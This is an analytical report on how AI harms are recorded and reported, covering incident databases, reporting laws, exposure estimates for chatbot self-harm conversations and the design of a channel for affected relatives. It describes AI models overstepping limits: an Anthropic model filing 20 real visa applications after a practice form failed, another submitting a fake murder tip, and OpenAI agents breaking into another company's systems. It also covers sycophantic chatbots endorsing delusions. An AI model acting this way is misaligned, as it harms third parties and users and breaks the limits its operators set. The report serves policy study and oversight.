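The accuracy of facial recognition software in tests is a poor guide to how many mistakes it makes in real investigations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2023 that the best programs produced a correct match in 99.9% of searches of a mug-shot database. But surveillance pictures are often blurred, and if the culprit is not in the database, the software can only return people who look similar.

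Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black, and studies have found higher rates of false matches for people of colour. Racial prejudice may also have made some detectives less willing to believe a suspect. These cases are not enough to separate the two effects, and several of the people wrongly arrested were white.

### Scoring the six predictions

The scores below apply to the record up to early December 2026, which is mostly cases that lawyers or reporters took up rather than ordinary complaints.

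| Prediction | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions give non-physical harm low priority until someone dies | Contradicted | Ofcom opened an investigation over humiliating images within about two weeks, and OpenAI began withdrawing a flattering model in three days. The main protections for teenagers did follow deaths. |
| Reports succeed first under an older category | Supported | Garcia relied largely on product liability, the states on consumer law, Ofcom on existing duties about intimate images, and Osorio on the law of false arrest. |
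| Staff tell the person complaining to stop using the product | Undecided | X told St. Clair that the images broke no rule, and Brooks got automated replies. Neither case shows what staff usually advise. |
| Public recognition follows organized campaigns and lawsuits | Undecided | Lawsuits came before the main changes on self-harm. OpenAI acknowledged a risk to mental health from flattery before Brooks sued, and Ofcom acted on public reports. |
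| Rules change years before front-line practice does | Supported | Police forces told officers that a face match was only a lead, but wrongful arrests continued. |
| Officials take a low number of reports to mean little harm | Undecided | New York police keep no tally of mistaken matches, while OpenAI has estimated how many of its users may be in crisis. |

Officials have long treated sexual images of children as an emergency, so the prediction about non-physical harm might have held if Grok had made only pictures of adults. That does not explain why OpenAI withdrew its flattering model, but the decision may have been easy because the company could please most of its users by returning to the previous version.

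Few laws on AI harm were in force when these people complained, so they had few alternatives to relying on consumer protection law and claims of false arrest. A fairer test will be whether complaints under newer laws, such as the European ban on tools for making fake nudes, get results as quickly.

Detroit offers evidence for and against the prediction about rules and practice. In 2019 its police had a policy that treated a face match as only a lead, but in February 2023 they wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match. In 2024 the city settled a lawsuit over an earlier wrongful arrest, and officers may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up. The ACLU's April 2026 list of publicized cases includes no Detroit arrest made after the settlement. A court-enforceable agreement may therefore change practice faster than a department's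 own policy, though absence from such a list is weaker evidence than an independent check of police files.

The New York police and OpenAI responded very differently to low counts of reported harm. A police spokesman called it "factually inaccurate" to say that the department had made false arrests based on facial recognition, although the department doesn't track how often matches are wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates, based on users' conversations rather than complaints, of how many users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent in a given week. The estimates brought the company bad publicity, and plaintiffs could use them against it. The New York police could similarly estimate how often matches are wrong by following up a random sample of past matches.

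## What AI incident databases and reporting laws record

Allan Brooks struggled to report his conversation with ChatGPT to OpenAI. Outside AI companies, two large public databases now collect AI incidents, and governments have begun to require or request reports. Most of these channels would have been of little use to Brooks because they depend on news coverage or were built for security failures and disasters.

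### Where a report can go

The table compares six channels. The legal definitions and most of the deadlines come from Sidhu and colleagues, and the database details come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The last row describes *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which three US agencies, NIST (technical standards), NSA (intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity), published in October 2026.

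| Channel | Who reports | What qualifies | Deadline | Who sees the result | Could a person harmed by a chatbot use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | None | The public | Yes, most easily with a news story or court filing |
| OECD monitor | Nobody has to; software gathers news stories | Actual harm, or a hazard that could plausibly lead to it | None | The public | Only after the press has covered her case |
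| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that supply or use "high-risk" systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities | No, the company reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models must; the public may | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | Hardly ever, because the definition is so narrow |
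| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models, from 2027 | The same as in California | 72 hours, according to the governor when she signed it | A new state office, DIGIT | No |
| US federal guidance | Organizations that train or test advanced AI agents, voluntarily | Significant actions by an agent that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits; near misses | None that binds | Federal agencies and affected parties, with some public sharing | Only if such an action affected her |

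The AI Incident Database is the most open of these, though few people use it to report their own experiences. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors pass on articles they happen to read. In September 2026 the front page showed five incidents, each based on a news story or a prosecutor's press release. Two were about police officers who had used licence-plate readers to track women. One of the officers worked in Kansas, where a local television station had reported his arrest in October 2022, nearly four years earlier. In another incident, software transcribing a patient's appointment in Australia made up a claim that she took psychedelic mushrooms, which went into her medical record.

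Brooks could have submitted his case to the database before any reporter called him, perhaps by writing it up online first, and researchers might then have found it. But the editors run an archive, so they can't make OpenAI answer him. A public entry also has little appeal for someone ashamed of what happened, as many victims of image abuse are.

The OECD's monitor takes clusters of news articles from a media-tracking service and has no editor people can write to about a new case. A language model sorts the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, with reasons for the labels. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models because it feared that hackers would misuse them. The OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) shows that the software classed this as a hazard because no harm had yet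 occurred.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has the clearest deadlines, but it gives the injured person no part in making the report. It covers only high-risk systems, a category built around uses such as recruitment, credit and policing, so an ordinary companion chatbot may fall outside it. The reporting duty was originally due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, so Article 73 may have little to apply to until the new dates arrive. Article 55 separately requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has to combine or publish the reports from these two routes.

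California's law accepts reports from the public but defines a critical safety incident very narrowly, as one of four events: (1) someone steals, alters or gains access to the internal data of a frontier model (one of the most powerful general models), and a person dies or is hurt; (2) a catastrophic risk comes true; (3) the developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone; or (4) outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A chatbot flattering a user about mathematics for three weeks fits none of these. Even a suicide after months of conversation, such as Adam Raine's, would not ordinarily fit, since nobody had stolen the model or lost control of it in the usual sense.

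An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version borrows California's definition. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that the Act identifies dangerous models by how much money and computing power went into training them. A small model can do harm if someone gives it access to a bank account. Many models are also free to download, and their developers can't see how people use them. If a companion app runs on one of these models, the app's owner, whom the Act doesn't cover, may have the only record of a harmful conversation.

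The federal guidance is about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. It calls them "super intelligence" agents, using the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. A "control incident" occurs when an agent breaches its operator's limits by taking a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. This definition fits an agent that breaks out of a test environment, but not Grok making sexual images of women at users' request. The guidance recommends that developers set up a channel for reports from affected third parties, but someone whose chatbot agreed with her delusions would struggle to describe that as a control incident.

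These gaps have a political explanation as well as a technical one. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), by the founder of the AI Incident Database, argues that governments find it easier to collect security incidents because everyone, including companies, gains from fixing a security hole. A record of harm to customers helps those customers sue. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending, and a company's lawyers would see an honest internal account of a chatbot injury as evidence for the next plaintiff. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with security incidents and add other kinds later. That may be the quickest way to get any federal system, but it would leave harms to people like Brooks until later. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June, would define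 a much wider range of incidents and open a path to federal reporting.

### Twenty visa applications and a false murder tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions its models had taken during testing and internal use. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), it filed one in May and the other nineteen in August, and the department had processed none of them when the problem was discovered. If someone had noticed the first application at once and repaired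 the test, the other nineteen might not have been sent.

In the other case, on 18 July, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a site where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings. The model submitted a made-up tip, writing as someone who might know about a case. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticized the company for taking two months to tell them.

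Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. It detected the tip in late September and notified the police in early October. If the exact dates were 25 September and 5 October, detection took 69 days and notification took ten. The notification would have met a 15-day legal deadline that starts at discovery, even though the police had a false lead in a murder file for eleven weeks. A three-day deadline would have shortened the delay by only a week, whereas checking each test's logs when the test finished could have shortened it by about two months.

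The people who received the tip and the visa form could hardly have reported either as an AI incident. A detective reading the tip had no reason to suspect a language model, and a half-completed visa form looks as if the applicant gave up. The third-party reporting channel that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend would probably have received no report of either case. It could help more with harms that people recognize as coming from an AI system, including most complaints about chatbots.

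Neither California's definition nor New York's would have covered these events, because nobody died and there was no prospect of catastrophe. The visa applications fit the federal definition of a control incident well, because the model left the practice environment it had been told to use. The tip is harder to classify, because the model had been told to perform tasks on web pages and submitting the tip was such a task. It breached an "implicit" limit only if a tester who sends a model to random pages is implicitly telling it not to submit anything there.

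Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. This seems fair for forms that no one processed but more doubtful for a tip about a homicide, and Anthropic is assessing its own incidents. The company did not name the affected organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so the report gives less detail than a researcher would want. Still, Anthropic published it when no law would have required it to, briefed the White House, and notified each government agency involved.

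The number of such events that become public depends on who looks for them. Matias and Zhang describe a security test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which weak safeguards allowed the company's models to break into another AI company's systems. Other developers then checked their own records and soon found similar incidents that they had missed or not disclosed. The count rose because developers searched their records, so the increase is not evidence of a sudden change in the models.

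The federal government reacted to the October disclosures within days. A White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing the process. The agencies issued their guidance the day after the task force's first formal meeting. In early November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as future work.

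### Six filters

According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm has to pass six filters before it appears in a public database. Suppose a companion chatbot persuades a man to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets, and some weeks later he has a mild stroke.

1. **Detection.** Someone has to notice the harm. A stroke is easy to notice, whereas a slow loss of friends is not.
2. **Attribution.** Someone has to connect it to an AI system. Daniel's doctor will not do this unless she asks why he stopped the tablets and he tells her.
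3. **Recording.** A record has to exist and survive. Daniel may have deleted the conversation.
4. **Disclosure.** The record has to reach a person who will report it, such as a journalist or a lawyer. The doctor has a duty of confidentiality, and Daniel may be embarrassed.
5. **Capture.** The database has to pick up the report. A paragraph in a Portuguese local paper could easily escape it.
6. **Scope.** The case has to meet the database's definition.

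The losses at each filter multiply. If half of all cases like Daniel's pass each filter, only one in 64 passes all six and reaches the database. If four in five cases of a more conspicuous harm, such as a fatal crash involving a driverless car, pass each filter, about one in four reaches it. The crash is less than twice as likely to pass any one filter, but about 17 times as likely to be recorded. These percentages are invented, and in practice the filters are not independent, but the example shows how a modest bias at each step can badly distort what the database records.

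Mengesha and colleagues expect harms to be most likely to pass the filters when they are sudden, dramatic, new and clearly caused by AI, especially if the victim speaks English, has money and is willing to talk. Their example is an American chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral until the company has to comment. They think cases of algorithmic bias that reach the courts have a moderate chance of passing. The least likely to pass is a harm such as a credit-scoring model marking down people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. Nobody there can afford to sue, no reporter writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the pattern.

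Chatbot harm can fall at either end of this range. A teenager's suicide followed by a lawsuit gets through all six filters. The case of a man who confides in a chatbot for a year and stops seeing his friends will probably be lost at the second, because he and everyone he knows will say he has become a bit withdrawn. Someone who looks only at the databases could conclude that chatbots sometimes cause deaths but rarely cause lesser harm, when they might cause a great deal of moderate harm.

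Databases can also overcount incidents. By mid-2026 the OECD monitor listed 9,218 incidents, more than six times the 1,460 in the AI Incident Database, although both draw heavily on the same news. One reason is that the monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window. It may therefore record one death as three incidents if the death makes the news in January, a lawsuit follows in August, and a magazine covers it the next spring. The monitor also includes articles about general trends that describe no particular event.

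The opposite problem occurs when one entry covers many victims. Some entries in the AI Incident Database describe a single injury and others describe hundreds. Sidhu and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on how to count a recurring failure. The Grok episode might reasonably count as one incident, because one product had one fault, or as many thousands, because each picture showed a person. An annual total that mixes the two methods is very hard to interpret.

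### Self-harm conversations in 2024 and 2025

Even a perfect count of harms would not show how often people used the system. If a town's buses injure twice as many passengers as last year but carry four times as many, each journey has become safer even though more people are hurt. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate exposure, the number of occasions on which a harm could have occurred, separately from the harm itself. They borrow the idea from epidemiology, which has long worked with incomplete reports and populations of unknown size.

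Their main example is the number of conversations per calendar year in which a person in the United States seeks support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. No public source gives this number, so they estimate it by combining other figures.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That figure is the main basis for an estimate of how many such conversations Americans have with AI chatbots. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, and roughly 18% of its users are American, which makes 25 million. Because ChatGPT had about three-quarters of the traffic to the main AI chatbots, together they had about 34 million American users a week, and 0.15% of that is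 around 51,000 people. By December 2025 the estimated weekly total had grown to 243 million Americans, and 0.15% of that is about 365,000. Assuming steady growth between those dates, the weekly figures add up to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

The estimate of how many of these conversations went badly is based on OpenAI's tests of its own models, which sorted replies into desired and undesired. It counts 60% of replies as undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update. That gives 2.4 million inadequate conversations in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025.

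The number of conversations that went badly rose by about two-thirds, from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. The rate fell from 0.60 to 0.33, as total conversations grew from 4 million to 12 million. The paper calls this pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while the harm rate is flat or falling. If the rate had also risen, the pattern would have been "escalating". "Mitigating" is an unfortunate name for a year in which an extra 1.6 million conversations went badly, and the paper warns that the label does not indicate the scale of the harm.

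The annual totals also hide a rise and fall during 2025. On the same assumptions, about 31,000 conversations a week went badly in January 2024 (60% of 51,000). If use grew steadily, that number would have reached about 140,000 a week by July 2025. By December it would have fallen to about 29,000 (8% of 365,000), slightly below where it started, even though there were seven times as many of these conversations. The increase in the yearly total therefore comes from the first seven months of 2025. A regulator who saw only the yearly totals, 2.4 million and then 4 million, might demand action in January 2026, after the problem had already shrunk by most of its size. Monthly figures would have given the regulator much better reason for alarm in July. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period.

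Both totals depend on large assumptions, and the most doubtful is the 60%. OpenAI measured undesired replies on what it called challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a model that fails most of the hard cases may handle ordinary ones well. If so, both totals are too high, perhaps by a lot. The calculation also applies the October 2025 figure of 0.15% to every week since January 2024. But twice as many American adults used chatbots for health information in 2025 as in 2024, so the share of users raising suicidal thoughts may also have risen. In that case, exposure grew faster than the estimate suggests. One person may also have several such conversations in a week, or one that lasts a month and is counted four or five times.

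The calculation treats every other chatbot as if it were ChatGPT, whose share of the traffic was shrinking. This matters most for apps like Character.AI, which had about 45 million monthly users in 2025. They are popular with teenagers, and their invented characters tend to agree with whatever the user says. Improvements to GPT-5 did not help those users. The average risk could fall while the risk to a 14-year-old on a companion app stayed the same or rose. The authors suggest studying teenagers and such apps separately.

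Some of these errors affect the totals more than the trend. If OpenAI's tests had overstated failures by a factor of two throughout, the true totals would be 1.2 million and 2 million, but the rate would still have fallen by almost half, from 0.30 to 0.17. An error that changed over time would distort the trend too. For example, if OpenAI had trained its newer models on conversations much like those in its tests, the drop from 60% to 8% would exaggerate the improvement in real use.

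### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues give "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8% and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. To get these figures, they first guessed how far off each estimate might be. They allowed a factor of two either way for the harm figures, so the 2.4 million could plausibly be 1.2 to 4.8 million and the 4 million could be 2 to 8 million. For exposure they allowed a factor of 1.5. A computer then repeatedly drew a random value from each of the four ranges, with values near the middle more likely, and worked out which category the result fell into. A result is "unclassifiable" when one of the trends is too flat to tell whether it is rising or falling.

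Excluding the unclassifiable share, the weights favour mitigating over escalating by six to one. That is decent support for saying that the rate fell, but the weights depend on guessed ranges. The paper describes these ranges as rough and gives no formal way of choosing them. If we assumed the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of five, the same data would give much weaker support. The 58.6% also doesn't account for possible mistakes in the method, such as using hard test conversations to stand for ordinary ones.

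### A handful of entries, millions of replies

Both databases were also searched for incidents that matched the study's question, and a language model did much of the sorting. Several of the resulting counts changed in very different ways.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Up nearly tenfold |
| Separate individual cases among those entries | 1 | 3 | Up threefold |
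| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | Up sixfold |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | Up threefold |
| Estimated conversations with an inadequate reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | Up by two-thirds |
| Share with an inadequate reply | 0.60 | 0.33 | Down by almost half |

A journalist could use the first row to report that chatbot self-harm incidents had risen nearly tenfold in a year, and a company spokesman could use the last to reply that the company's product had become almost twice as safe. Removing duplicates and general articles reduces the 77 entries to three cases, so the first row mostly measures the amount of press coverage.

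The entries in the AI Incident Database need the same care. Of the twelve from 2025, six describe individuals, three describe safety tests in which researchers got bad replies from a chatbot, and three describe a general pattern. One of the pattern entries is about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Researchers who added up the people and replies these twelve entries might represent got a total between about 10,000 and 110,000, compared with two the year before. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, so one company's decision to publish a statistic can make recorded harm appear to rise sharply.

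Dividing the three individual cases by the 4 million replies also wouldn't show that a bad reply almost never matters, because the two numbers count different things. The cases are people whose injury or death reached the news, often through a lawsuit over a chatbot's part in it, while the 4 million are replies that fell short of a standard. Many of those replies presumably did no lasting damage, but some may have contributed to deaths that nobody connected to a chatbot, and a person who died may have received hundreds of them. Neither number includes people whom chatbots may have talked out of hurting themselves. To find out how many people bad replies injured, researchers would need to link conversations to what happened to the people afterwards, for instance through hospital or coroners' records, under strict privacy protection.

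The method works worst for deliberate abuse. A companion app's users can be counted, but fraudsters don't disclose how many people they have tried to deceive with faked videos, and nobody reports the failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify either deepfake scams or cyberattacks. For sexual deepfakes, they recommend surveys that ask a sample of the population about their experiences, as the US Justice Department's stalking survey does.

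## Designing a reporting channel for people harmed by AI

Philip, a 34-year-old surveyor, has spent three months discussing earthquakes with a chatbot. He now believes the two of them can predict earthquakes and that the government is watching him because of it. He has stopped going to work and sleeps about three hours a night. Philip thinks nothing is wrong, so he won't file a report. His sister Nora wants to file one, but she has never used the chatbot, lives in another city, and has seen only the eleven screenshots he sent her.

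Nora will probably write to the company first. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers took product problems to the shop or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency 10%. Since 2023, China has required AI companies to give users a way to report problems, but elsewhere some developers have no form for reporting harm. A channel for Nora has to start at the company, but it also has to reach someone outside, or the company would be the only judge of complaints against itself. Governments also need the information. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the UK government to learn of novel harms, including those from AI companions, through incident reports rather than from the news.

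Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries and identified seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. The last column of the table gives the option that would suit Nora for each choice.

| Dimension | Options | A choice for Nora's report |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | Accountability, with a separate route for company staff |
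| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Anyone may report to the company or to an outside body |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety and rights; staff pass security reports to specialists |
| How far the risk has gone | A flaw, a flaw exposed to the outside world, a near miss, actual harm | Near misses and actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary for Nora; the company must answer |
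| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential |
| Action afterwards | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | A reply to Nora, referral, published totals, and audit if the totals look wrong |

Reporting systems meant for learning from incidents often need the opposite design from those meant for holding companies accountable. An engineer who noticed that a model was encouraging delusions may tell a body whose only job is to prevent a repeat, but he will probably keep quiet if that body can also fine his employer. Nora, however, wants the company to answer for what happened. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both goals, and they suggest building a separate system for each.

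### Starting with what happened

Forms for reporting intimate images often make the victim choose one category. Nora would have the same trouble with a menu that offered "self-harm", "inaccurate answer" and "billing". Her form should start with the question "What happened?" and an empty box, and she should be able to answer by telephone instead. Staff can then add as many categories as apply.

Sidhu and colleagues warn that an open question can produce a vague answer, so a few prompts should follow it: when Philip started using the chatbot, when he changed, and whether he improved when he stopped. Nora knows the dates only roughly, so she should be able to mark each one as known, estimated or unknown.

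The best evidence that untrained people can give useful accounts comes from medicine. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected drug side effects, began in 1964 after thalidomide caused birth defects. For four decades only health professionals could report to it, until the medicines regulator opened it to patients and their representatives in October 2005. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) compared 5,180 patient reports from the next two years with 20,949 from professionals.

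Patients used a median of 45 words to describe the reaction, while professionals used 15. In a closer reading of about 400 reports, 34% of patients mentioned an emotional effect, compared with 7% of professionals. Many patients also gave clues that doctors use to judge cause: 61% said the reaction began after they took the drug, 26% that it eased when they stopped, and 7% that it came back when they started again. Nora would give the same sort of clue if she wrote that Philip improved during a week without his phone and relapsed when he got it back. This would not be proof, since he may also have slept better that week.

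Some reports will fit no category, so the form needs an "other" option. Sidhu and colleagues point out that categories based on the AI methods of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other". New harms are therefore likely to appear there first, and a report like Nora's might well have gone there in 2023. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks of general-purpose AI may become apparent only after release, which is a good reason to give someone the job of reading the "other" reports every week. If staff keep the original accounts, they can count old reports again under any category they add.

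### Reports from relatives and bystanders

Yellow Card, the UK scheme for reporting suspected drug side effects, accepted reports from patients without filling up with trivial complaints, which companies might fear would happen if they opened a channel to the public. The regulator classed at least one reaction as serious in 58.3% of patient reports and 58.8% of reports from health professionals, though professionals reported more deaths and hospital admissions.

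Patients also helped analysts find possible new side effects. Analysts look for signals, which are combinations of drug and reaction that are reported unusually often. If 1% of all reports mention hair loss but 10% of the reports on one drug do, that drug deserves a closer look. Avery and colleagues found that pooling patients' and professionals' reports produced 508 signals that neither group's reports had produced alone. It also removed 186 signals that the professionals' reports had produced, presumably because the extra reports changed the proportions. Pooling produced 47 signals and removed eight for serious reactions missing from the drug's official description.

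Signals are only leads, and Avery and colleagues did not track whether the regulator acted on any of them. Professionals' reports produced signals at a higher rate than patients' reports. The study supports adding patients to a system that already has professionals, but it provides less evidence about a system that relies on the public alone, as a chatbot company's might.

Reports from relatives matter most when the harm affects someone's mind. The Yellow Card scheme takes reports from parents, carers and coroners. By January 2012 it had received reports of depression linked to 872 medicines and of fatal suicidal behaviour linked to 196, according to *Reporting of drug induced depression and fatal and non-fatal suicidal behaviour*. Other people had to report the deaths, and they will often have to report delusions too, because a severely deluded person is unlikely to do so.

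The public has to know that the channel exists. More than three years after Yellow Card opened to patients, only 172 of 2,028 adults in a national survey had heard of it. Almost half of the patients who reported had learned about it from a pharmacy. A link inside the chatbot would reach many users but not Nora, who doesn't use it, so psychiatric clinics and family doctors should tell people about the channel too. A website alone would also favour people with degrees. Of those who reported to Yellow Card online, 48% had a degree, compared with 28% of those who reported by post.

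Accepting reports from relatives carries a risk that drug safety reporting mostly avoids. A man in a custody dispute might report that his former wife has become delusional, hoping to learn what she tells her chatbot. Staff should therefore accept reports from anyone but tell the reporter nothing about the other person's account, including whether it exists.

### Saving the conversation

Nora has eleven screenshots, but the company may have three months of conversation, which it may soon delete. In the Yellow Card study, patients took a median of 104 days to report a reaction and professionals took 28, although most patient reports did not give the delay. If a chatbot company deleted conversations 30 days after a user closed them, a relative who took 104 days to report would usually be too late. Nora's report should therefore trigger a hold, which requires the company to make a locked copy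 of whatever still exists.

The conversation alone may not explain what went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records an investigator would need, including activity logs, details of how developers built and trained the system, and information about any tools it used. It also recommends keeping the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. The cause of ChatGPT's excessive flattery in April 2025 was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined badly. An investigator would need to know whether Philip was using that version.

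Chat logs are private, and Philip may have told the chatbot about his marriage, his debts and his sister. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what a report should contain from what a company should keep for investigators who ask for it, so Nora can file her report without attaching the log. Removing names from the log gives limited protection, because researchers have shown that people can often identify the person behind a supposedly anonymous record.

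Philip should ordinarily be told about the hold, but learning that someone has reported him and that a company is keeping a copy of his messages could reinforce his belief that the government is watching him. A reasonable rule might be to notify the user within a week unless a clinician advises waiting, and to have an outside body review every delay. The hold should also lapse after perhaps 90 days unless staff find grounds to extend it. Otherwise a stalker could stop a woman from deleting her own conversations by filing a report every few months.

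Staff would need Philip's consent, or a legal ground such as an emergency, to read the locked copy. If he refuses and is in no immediate danger, they may have to work from Nora's account and from tests of the model, which will sometimes not be enough to prove a real harm.

### A reply with a date and reasons

Nora's first reply could be automatic, like those Allan Brooks got from OpenAI, as long as it contains a case number and a date by which a named team will decide. The second should give the decision and the reasons for it. Without Philip's permission, the company can't tell her what he wrote or what the model answered, but it can tell her that a reviewer tested the model on an account like hers, found that it endorsed the false belief in long conversations, and sent the problem to the team that trains it. If the reviewer found no fault, the company can tell her that and explain what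 he checked.

Reasons also let outsiders distinguish dismissal from justified rejection. A reply such as "We tested the model on twelve conversations of this kind and it urged the user to see a doctor in all of them" may be wrong, but it gives Nora a specific claim to dispute, which "your report did not violate our policies" does not.

The evidence that replies encourage people to report is weak. Among 1,362 patients who answered a questionnaire about Yellow Card, 60.8% would have liked feedback and 32.9% had expected it, but 95.6% said they would report again. These patients had already completed both a report and a questionnaire, so they were probably more patient than most. Nora's situation also differs from that of someone reporting a rash, because her brother is still using the product.

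### Someone outside the company

American pilots can report their mistakes without giving their regulator evidence against them. Suppose a pilot descends below her assigned altitude. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could suspend her licence, but she can describe the error to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs. NASA removes her name and other identifying details before sharing the report. It returns the strip of the form with her name, stamped with the date, as proof that she filed it. The FAA may not use the report to punish her unless it describes an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the error some other way, it will generally waive the penalty as long as the error was inadvertent and she reported it within ten days.

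The FAA handed the system to NASA because pilots were more likely to trust an agency with no power over them. Wei and Heim add that regulators can have a reason to avoid collecting reports that make them look bad, and that other agencies have less reason to do so. Since 1975 the system has received more than two million reports, some of which revealed hazards no other source had. That number is good evidence that aviation workers trust the system, but it doesn't show how many crashes the system has prevented.

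The design has been less successful outside aviation. American railways have a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI companies may be just as reluctant to join, since they compete fiercely and guard technical details. Trade unions also help run some of the other aviation schemes, and AI companies have almost none.

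An ASRS for AI would mainly help the engineer who noticed the problem. Nora has made no mistake, so she doesn't need immunity, but she does need confidentiality because Philip might stop speaking to her if he learned that she had reported him. Investigators may need to call her back, so she should not be completely anonymous.

The railway figures are a reason not to rely on companies to report voluntarily. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes combining three kinds of reporting. Companies would have to report certain incidents, organizations and individuals could report others voluntarily, and the public would have its own easily accessible channel. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could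 compare. They also want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, as accident boards do in transport.

Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting changes how companies behave. A study that Wei and Heim cite found that when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, identity theft complaints fell by about 10%, possibly because the companies became more careful. Reporting rules are likely to have less effect if there is no penalty for breaking them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 19 of 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents stated no consequence for failing to report.

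Dixon and Frase deliberately leave out customer complaints to companies, but Nora starts by complaining to the company. Her channel therefore needs a link between the company's desk and the outside body, which an appeal would provide. If the company rejects her report or misses its own deadline, she could ask the outside body to look at the case. The company would then have to hand over its reasons and, where the law allows, the locked copy.

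The outside body needs the power to investigate. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research centre GovAI, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports serious incidents, investigates them independently or learns from them. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in 2026, California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules did not require an independent investigation. If a break-in at another company does not lead to a compulsory outside investigation, a surveyor's delusions probably won't either.

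### When a report becomes evidence

Fear of liability is one of the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting incidents. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law protected their reports from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Some firms may also keep fewer records so that they have less to hand over in a lawsuit.

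*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering companies liability protection, or credit with regulators for good faith, when they disclose near misses. India's official guidelines propose a national AI incident database in which reporting carries no threat of penalty. These ideas work well for near misses because no one was injured, so the protection doesn't weaken anyone's claim.

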